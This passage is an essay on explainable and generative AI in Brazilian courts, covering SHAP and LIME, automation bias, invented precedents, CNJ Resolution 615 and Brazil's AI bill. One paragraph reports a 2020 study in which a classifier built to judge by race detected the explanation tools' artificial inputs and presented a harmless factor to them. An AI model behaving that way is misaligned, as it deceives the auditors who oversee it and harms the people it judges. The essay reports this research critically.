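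One of their examples is an image classifier that mistook huskies for wolves when there was snow in the picture, because most of the wolves in its training photographs stood in snow. A method called LIME exposed the mistake by hiding different patches of a picture and using the changes in the model's answer to estimate which patches mattered most. Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin, who published the original experiment in 2016, had planted the fault. Of 27 students with some training in machine learning, 10 trusted the classifier before seeing the explanations and three did afterwards. The explanations helped by making people trust a faulty model less, so explainability may not always build the confidence in their tools that courts hope for.

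### An appeal and a precedent

SHAP, the other method that Alves and Andrade describe, scores each feature of a case by its influence on the result. It adapts a formula that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in the 1950s for sharing a group's winnings among its members.

Suppose a customer sues a bank to recover a monthly fee, loses, and appeals. The court's software scores her appeal's match with a binding precedent at 88 out of 100. The precedent holds that banks may charge fees listed in the contract. The model uses only three features of the appeal: the words "monthly fee", a reference to a contract clause, and the statement that the bank never provided the service the fee covered.

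SHAP starts from the model's average score for all appeals, say 20, and measures how the score changes as each feature is added. A feature's effect can depend on the order. If "monthly fee" comes first, it adds 40 points and the clause then adds 30. If the clause comes first, it adds 20 and "monthly fee" then adds 50. SHAP averages over all possible orders, which gives 45 points to "monthly fee" and 25 to the clause. The missing service subtracts two points in any order.

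| | Points |
|---|---|
| Average score for all appeals | 20 |
| "Monthly fee" | +45 |
| Reference to a contract clause | +25 |
| Service never provided | −2 |
| Score for this appeal | 88 |

In general, the contribution of a feature *i* is the average, over all orders in which the features can be added, of *f*(*S* with *i*) − *f*(*S*), where *S* is the set of features that come before *i* and *f*(*S*) is the model's average score when only the features in *S* are known. The contributions add up to the difference between the average score and the score in the case. A real model has too many features to try every order, so programs estimate the contributions.

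The customer can see from this table that her main argument, that she had paid for nothing, barely affected the match. She can tell the court that the software linked her case to the precedent because of shared vocabulary, and ask the judges to distinguish her case from it.

She cannot tell from the table whether the precedent applies. Under Article 489 of the CPC 2015, a court that relies on a precedent must identify the precedent's grounds and show that the new case fits them. The precedent may allow the fee because the customer agreed to it, in which case the missing service makes no difference to her claim. Or the earlier court may have assumed that the bank had provided the service, in which case the precedent does not cover her. The scores would be the same either way. *Inteligência artificial e jurisdição* (2022) draws the limits on AI in judging from the same article and its counterpart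 in criminal procedure.

Alves and Andrade recount that early attempts at explainable software, such as Stanford's Mycin, mostly restated the rules the program had applied. Later researchers objected that this was a justification, not an explanation of how the system worked. A court, however, owes the losing party a justification, and an accurate account of what caused the output is at most evidence that the justification is missing or weak. Andrade and Nunes conflate the two when they describe explainable models as able to "explain and justify" their reasoning.

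The parties also need a chance to use what they learn. Barbosa (2023), a master's dissertation, tests the idea that explainable models could make algorithmic work on precedents democratically legitimate, but only alongside changes to procedure and a new reading of due process and the *contraditório*. This idea is closer to Nunes's own theory than the image of a glass box is. The bank's customer, for example, would receive the table before the ruling and have time to respond to it.

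### Doubts about after-the-fact explanations

All of this assumes that the table accurately reflects the model. SHAP and LIME infer a network's behaviour from how its output changes when the input does, without examining its internal workings, and some of the altered inputs are unlike any real case. In 2020 Dylan Slack and colleagues, using data that included COMPAS records, built a classifier that judged real people by race alone but switched to a harmless factor whenever it received one of the artificial records that these methods generate. The explanations often pointed to the harmless factor, and LIME was more vulnerable than SHAP. A court's own engineers are unlikely to cheat in this way, but the experiment shows that a reassuring explanation proves little unless someone can also examine the model. Lima, in a student thesis, proposes a tool for testing how reliable LIME's explanations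 are.

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin went further in 2019, arguing that serious decisions should rely only on models that people can understand directly. She reasoned that a simple explanation of a complex model must be wrong in some cases, because if it always matched the model, nobody would need the model. Her example was a short list of rules, based mainly on age and past offences, that predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS. Resolution 332 similarly directed courts to favour techniques that show their steps. But matching long legal texts is harder to reduce to a few rules, and a court that insisted on such rules might lose much of the accuracy that makes a tool like PEDRO useful.

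In *Inteligência artificial em decisões judiciais*, Morais and Mafra (2023) conclude that courts should not use AI programs to make or support decisions until the programs are highly transparent and explainable. Their objection applies to rulings that need reasoned argument, not to purely administrative steps. Like Nunes and Marques, they object that opacity defeats the right of defence, and they argue that it also keeps judges from properly giving reasons. They also distrust private developers, whose interests may differ from the public's, although this concern applies less to Sinapses, Victor and PEDRO, which courts and a public university built.

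A practical argument for their stricter line is automation bias, the tendency of people who review a machine's proposals to accept them. A judge with thousands of pending cases has a strong incentive to do so, and software that formally only supports decisions may end up making many of them. Andrade and Nunes ask for "very careful" use but do not say how a court would know that its judges had stopped checking the software's proposals.

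But a ban on all opaque support would also cover outputs that a judge can check without understanding the software. When PEDRO suggests a precedent, the judge and both parties can read it and argue about whether it applies, just as they could if a clerk had found it. They can't check a defendant's risk score this way, so the case for requiring an explanation is much stronger there. Even with PEDRO, they can check only what the tool displays. If it ranks a helpful precedent too low for the judge to notice, and the customer's lawyer doesn't know of it either, nobody in the case will notice the omission. An explanation of the displayed suggestions would not reveal it. To find such omissions, the court would have to test the tool regularly on cases whose correct precedents it already knew.

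## Generative AI, the courts' new rules and Brazil's AI bill, 2023–2026

Generative AI can write new text, including the reasons for a judgment, whereas the court tools of 2020–2023 mostly sorted texts that people had written. Andrade and Nunes mentioned generative AI in their 2023 article, submitted less than a year after ChatGPT appeared. They wrote that such models allow extraordinary uses in law "com as cautelas necessárias" (with the necessary precautions), because the models invent answers and present them with enormous confidence. The remark is part of one sentence in a survey of court software, and the article does not list the precautions. No later text has come to light in which Nunes discusses AI-written judgments or Brazil's AI bill.

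The article's general rule, that AI may support judges but not receive the power to judge, covers generative models. But these models weaken the 2018 objection to machine judges, that a score without reasons gives a party nothing to challenge. A language model will generate reasons on request, in the form Article 489 of the CPC 2015 requires. This may be a harder problem for Nunes's theory of procedure than opacity. The duty to give reasons lets a losing party check whether an argument influenced the judge, but a model can write a fluent answer to every argument in a brief even if no judge has read it.

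### Precedents that did not exist

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Citations of Brazilian rulings follow a fixed pattern (type of appeal, number, state, reporting judge, date), so a model can easily produce a convincing citation of a ruling that doesn't exist. In November 2023 the legal news site ConJur reported that a federal judge had signed a judgment citing invented rulings of the Superior Court of Justice. The losing side's lawyer discovered them and complained. The judge blamed a staff member's mistake and the workload, and the CNJ opened an inquiry.

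Lawyers have made the same mistake. Correio Braziliense (2025) describes a complaint to the Supreme Federal Court, Reclamação 78.890, in which Justice Cristiano Zanin could not find the decisions the claimant cited. Zanin ordered the court to notify the national bar association and its Bahia branch. The same article mentions a 2025 ruling in which the Superior Court of Justice also pointed to precedents that did not exist.

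In the 2023 case, an opponent with something to gain found the judge's error, as Nunes's theory would predict. But an invented case number is the easiest kind of error to catch, because anyone can look it up. It takes longer to notice that a draft misdescribes a real precedent. Brazil's small-claims courts allow claimants to appear without a lawyer, and those who do may never notice such an error.

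### What judges and staff were already doing

The CNJ knew little about how widely its courts used these tools, so it asked judges and court staff. Maranhão (2024), in *O uso da Inteligência Artificial Generativa no Poder Judiciário Brasileiro*, reports that about half had tried generative AI, though not necessarily at work. Most of those who had tried it used it rarely or occasionally. People who also studied or taught used it more.

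Respondents often used the tools for general research and to look for precedents. Maranhão considers generative AI unsuitable as a search engine because it may refer to facts or documents that do not exist, and accepts such searches only if someone verifies the results. Yet even respondents who had never used the tools thought they were suitable for finding case law.

Most users relied on public online tools, and very few used tools supplied by their court. Most also said they did not tell colleagues or superiors about it. Maranhão links this silence to doubts about whether the use was lawful, and warns that it keeps others in the office from knowing which texts need checking. The figures may understate use, since people who suspect they are breaking a rule have a reason not to report it, even in a survey.

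Maranhão therefore recommends that courts provide official tools and train people to use them. Some courts have done so. In December 2024 the Supreme Federal Court launched MARIA, which summarises opinions and drafts reports on appeals. ApoIA began at the federal appeals court that covers Rio de Janeiro, and the CNJ has since offered it to other courts. It summarises case files and drafts texts such as headnotes, the short summaries at the top of Brazilian rulings. Courts can monitor how their staff use these tools, but not how they use private ChatGPT accounts.

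### Resolution 615

In 2024 the CNJ rejected a request to stop judges using ChatGPT and left the matter to a working group it had created the previous November. The CNJ's *Portaria Presidência N. 338, de 30 de novembro de 2023* (2023) explains that the group was needed because the 2020 rules dealt with software that courts built, alone or with partners, for specific tasks, whereas language models answer almost any question from anyone. The group's 30 members included Maranhão and José Faustino Macêdo, the Recife judge who had said that ELIS, in a way, decides. Nunes was not a member, and the CNJ's *Portaria Presidência Nº 270 de 27 de agosto de 2025* (2025) does not list him on the committee that supervises the new rules.

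Those rules are in the CNJ's *Resolução Nº 615, de 11 de março de 2025* (2025). They sort uses of AI by risk.

| Risk | Examples | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Excessive | Predicting crime or reoffending from a person's traits or behaviour; ranking people by social situation to assess their claims; reading emotions from biometric data | Ban |
| High | Weighing evidence; classifying conduct as a crime; reaching conclusions on how a law or precedent applies to particular facts | Impact assessment, regular audits and continuous monitoring |
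| Low | Transcribing hearings; finding relevant precedents; drafting supporting text on the judge's instructions | Lighter monitoring |

A Brazilian court could no longer adopt a tool like COMPAS to predict reoffending. Using AI to draft a judgment counts as low risk if the judge supervises the work, finalises the text and gives the instructions, especially on the merits.

The last condition matters most. Suppose a passenger sues an airline over a cancelled flight, and the airline blames a storm. One judge reads the file, finds no weather record in it, and tells the software to draft a judgment rejecting the defence and awarding R$5,000. Another uploads the file and asks for a judgment. The two drafts might be identical, but in the second case the software has determined how the law applies to the facts, which the CNJ classes as high risk. The resolution forbids using private or outside language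 models for that purpose. But if the second judge uses a personal account, the court has no record of the request.

Data Privacy Brasil's *IA e as mudanças no judiciário brasileiro* (2025) highlights two further safeguards. Systems must allow detailed review of the content they generate and the data they process, and judges must be free to change any output. When the CNJ approved the rules in February 2025, Itabira Online reported that judges must interpret, verify and revise AI-written drafts and remain fully responsible for the decisions and the information in them. If their court offers no chatbot, judges may use privately contracted ones under conditions that include training and limits on confidential data.

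Luiz Fernando Bandeira de Mello, the CNJ member who oversaw the drafting, said that nobody would be judged by a robot. Luís Roberto Barroso, then president of the CNJ and the Supreme Court, and Patrícia Perrone Campos Mello offer a longer defence in *Artificial Intelligence in the Judiciary* (2025), arguing that courts can reconcile innovation with fundamental rights if people remain responsible and continuously monitor the technology. Maranhão's survey supports part of this defence, since judges and staff were already using chatbots in secret and might well have continued under a ban.

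### Can judges really check the drafts?

All of this depends on judges reviewing drafts properly, which automation bias makes difficult. Maranhão names automation bias and lack of transparency as the two main ethical concerns about text generators in courts.

A 2023 experiment on radiologists suggests how strong the effect can be. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 of them to classify mammograms with the help of suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers deliberately made 12 of the 40 suggestions in the main test wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80 per cent of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82 and about 45 per cent.

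Unlike these radiologists, judges have two parties who argue about the answer, and a judge who reads both briefs first has reasons to doubt a bad draft. But with ten new cases a day, a judge working eight hours has 48 minutes per case, including hearings. The judge can save the most time by reading the draft first and the briefs only if something looks wrong. The draft then anchors the judge, as the suggested prices did in the used-car experiment, and the judge sees the parties' arguments only as the software has presented them. Requiring judges to record a provisional outcome before they see a draft would counter this, and would also show whether the instructions came first.

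The best reply on the CNJ's behalf is that judges have long signed drafts by clerks and interns, as Viana pointed out in 2021. A judge who skims a clerk's draft is no better a safeguard than one who skims a machine's. But a clerk can tell the judge which document was hard to interpret, and a clerk's misunderstanding affects one office. If hundreds of judges use the same model, they may all receive the same misreading of a precedent, and appeal judges who also use it may be less likely to notice the mistake.

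Full responsibility gives judges a reason to be careful only if someone can discover when they weren't. A small-claims appeal panel in Brasília enforced this responsibility by annulling a judgment written with the help of generative AI, in a case involving Banco Inter (TJDFT, *Acórdão Nº 2040029*). The panel cited Resolution 615 and found no effective human reasoning, which violated due process, the *contraditório* and the duty to give reasons. It also relied on the possibility of error in a tool at an early stage of development. This second ground will weaken as models improve, but the lack of human reasoning would still be a ground for annulling a flawless draft if no judge had thought about the case.

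To raise this objection, a party must know or suspect that software wrote the text. Resolution 615 lets judges choose whether to mention generative AI in a decision, though the court's internal system must record its use. According to Correio Braziliense, one Brasília judge, Flávio Augusto Martins Leite, states in judgments that AI helped produce them. Maranhão found that foreign courts with rules on AI use required disclosure to colleagues but not to the parties, although UNESCO treats disclosure to outsiders as part of responsible use. One argument against telling the parties is that judges do not disclose which clerk wrote a draft, and that a notice would encourage losing parties to attack the tool instead of the ruling. But the internal record will not help a party who cannot see it, and audits find only the problems auditors look for. The CNJ committee's remit includes auditing every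 system before courts introduce it and periodically afterwards, "whenever possible".

### Brazil's AI bill

Resolution 615 binds only the courts, while PL 2338/2023 would regulate AI throughout the economy and the state, and could give litigants rights that do not depend on the CNJ. The bill began with a commission of jurists that the Senate set up in 2022 to draft a replacement for three earlier bills. Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva of the Superior Court of Justice chaired the commission, and Laura Schertel Mendes was its rapporteur. The Senado Federal's *Audiências Públicas* does not list Nunes among the speakers invited to the commission's four days of hearings.

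The Senado Federal's *Ata da 4ª Reunião, Ordinária, da Comissão de Juristas* (2022) records one of those hearings, at which Jamila Venturini of the digital rights group Derechos Digitales described Brazil's emergency aid during the pandemic. Citing a study by the research centre InternetLab, Venturini said that an algorithm had decided who received the money, without human review or an administrative appeal. People wrongly refused aid had to sue, which overloaded the courts. A right to contest such decisions within the agency could therefore reduce litigation as well as protect applicants.

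Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of the Senate, introduced the jurists' text as a bill in May 2023. It bans some uses of AI and sets duties for high-risk ones, including a duty to assess their likely effects on people's rights. Vilela, in a local newspaper, gives autonomous weapons and crime prediction as examples of banned uses. Companies that break the rules could be fined up to R$50 million per violation.

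Critics who found the bill too burdensome objected for different reasons. At an October 2023 hearing, recorded in the Senado Federal's *Ata da 11ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial* (2023), Marcela Mattiuzzo spoke for Ibrac, an institute that studies competition and consumer law. She accepted risk-based regulation but objected that the bill gave people the same rights against every system, however harmless. She also said that a law with detailed rights and duties should fit Brazil's strategic goals for AI, which the country had only begun to discuss. The lawyer Patrícia Peck favoured a short law of essential principles, with further rules for each sector, because general wording would age quickly and might obstruct innovation. In its *Nota técnica Substitutivo PL 2338* (2024), ITS Rio focused on small firms, research and supervised trials of new products,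 and complained that hearings and technical notes had drawn too narrow a range of people. SEESP, a São Paulo engineers' union, instead praises the process as broadly participatory in its *Nota Legislativa relacionada ao PL 2338/2023*, and counts 12 public hearings.

Others thought the protections were too weak. Venturini had told the jurists that principles alone would not protect anyone, and wanted public bodies to study a system's effects on human rights before adopting it. In its *Nota Técnica • Projeto de Lei N° 2338/2023* (2023), Coalizão Direitos na Rede, a coalition of civil-society groups, called for active duties of transparency and diversity from the design stage and warned that the law would otherwise endorse existing discrimination. Just before the vote, senators took social networks' content-recommendation systems off the high-risk list, an important defeat for these groups.

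The Senate passed the bill on 10 December 2024. Brasil de Fato's *Senado aprova PL da inteligência artificial* (2024) reports that the bill had received almost 200 amendments and that a deal between the parties allowed it through committee. The industry confederation CNI, Google and Meta had resisted the bill, according to Brasil de Fato.

The approved text largely meets Mattiuzzo's objection. Everyone affected by AI keeps basic rights to information, privacy and non-discrimination, but only people affected by high-risk systems may demand an explanation, contest the result and obtain human review. The right to human review also depends on the context, the risk and the state of the technology.

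For the courts, much therefore depends on which of their systems count as high risk. The 2023 version included systems that help judges investigate facts and apply the law. The Senate kept them on the list only where they threaten individual liberties and the democratic rule of law, and excluded administrative tools. Software that weighs evidence against a criminal defendant would surely qualify, but software that drafts thousands of judgments on bank fees might not, since nobody's liberty is at stake. If it didn't, the customers would have no right under the bill to an explanation of how it treated their arguments. Brazilian courts have most reason to automate this kind of mass litigation.

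The right to information may not help those customers either. It covers interactions with AI systems, and reading a judgment signed by a judge is arguably not one. A clause requiring courts to disclose AI-written drafts to the parties would settle the question.

The bill then went to the Chamber of Deputies, where a special committee took it up in 2025. It is unclear whether the Chamber had voted on it by December 2026. Until such a law takes effect, litigants' main protections against unchecked drafts are the procedural code and Resolution 615, which the CNJ can change without congressional approval.
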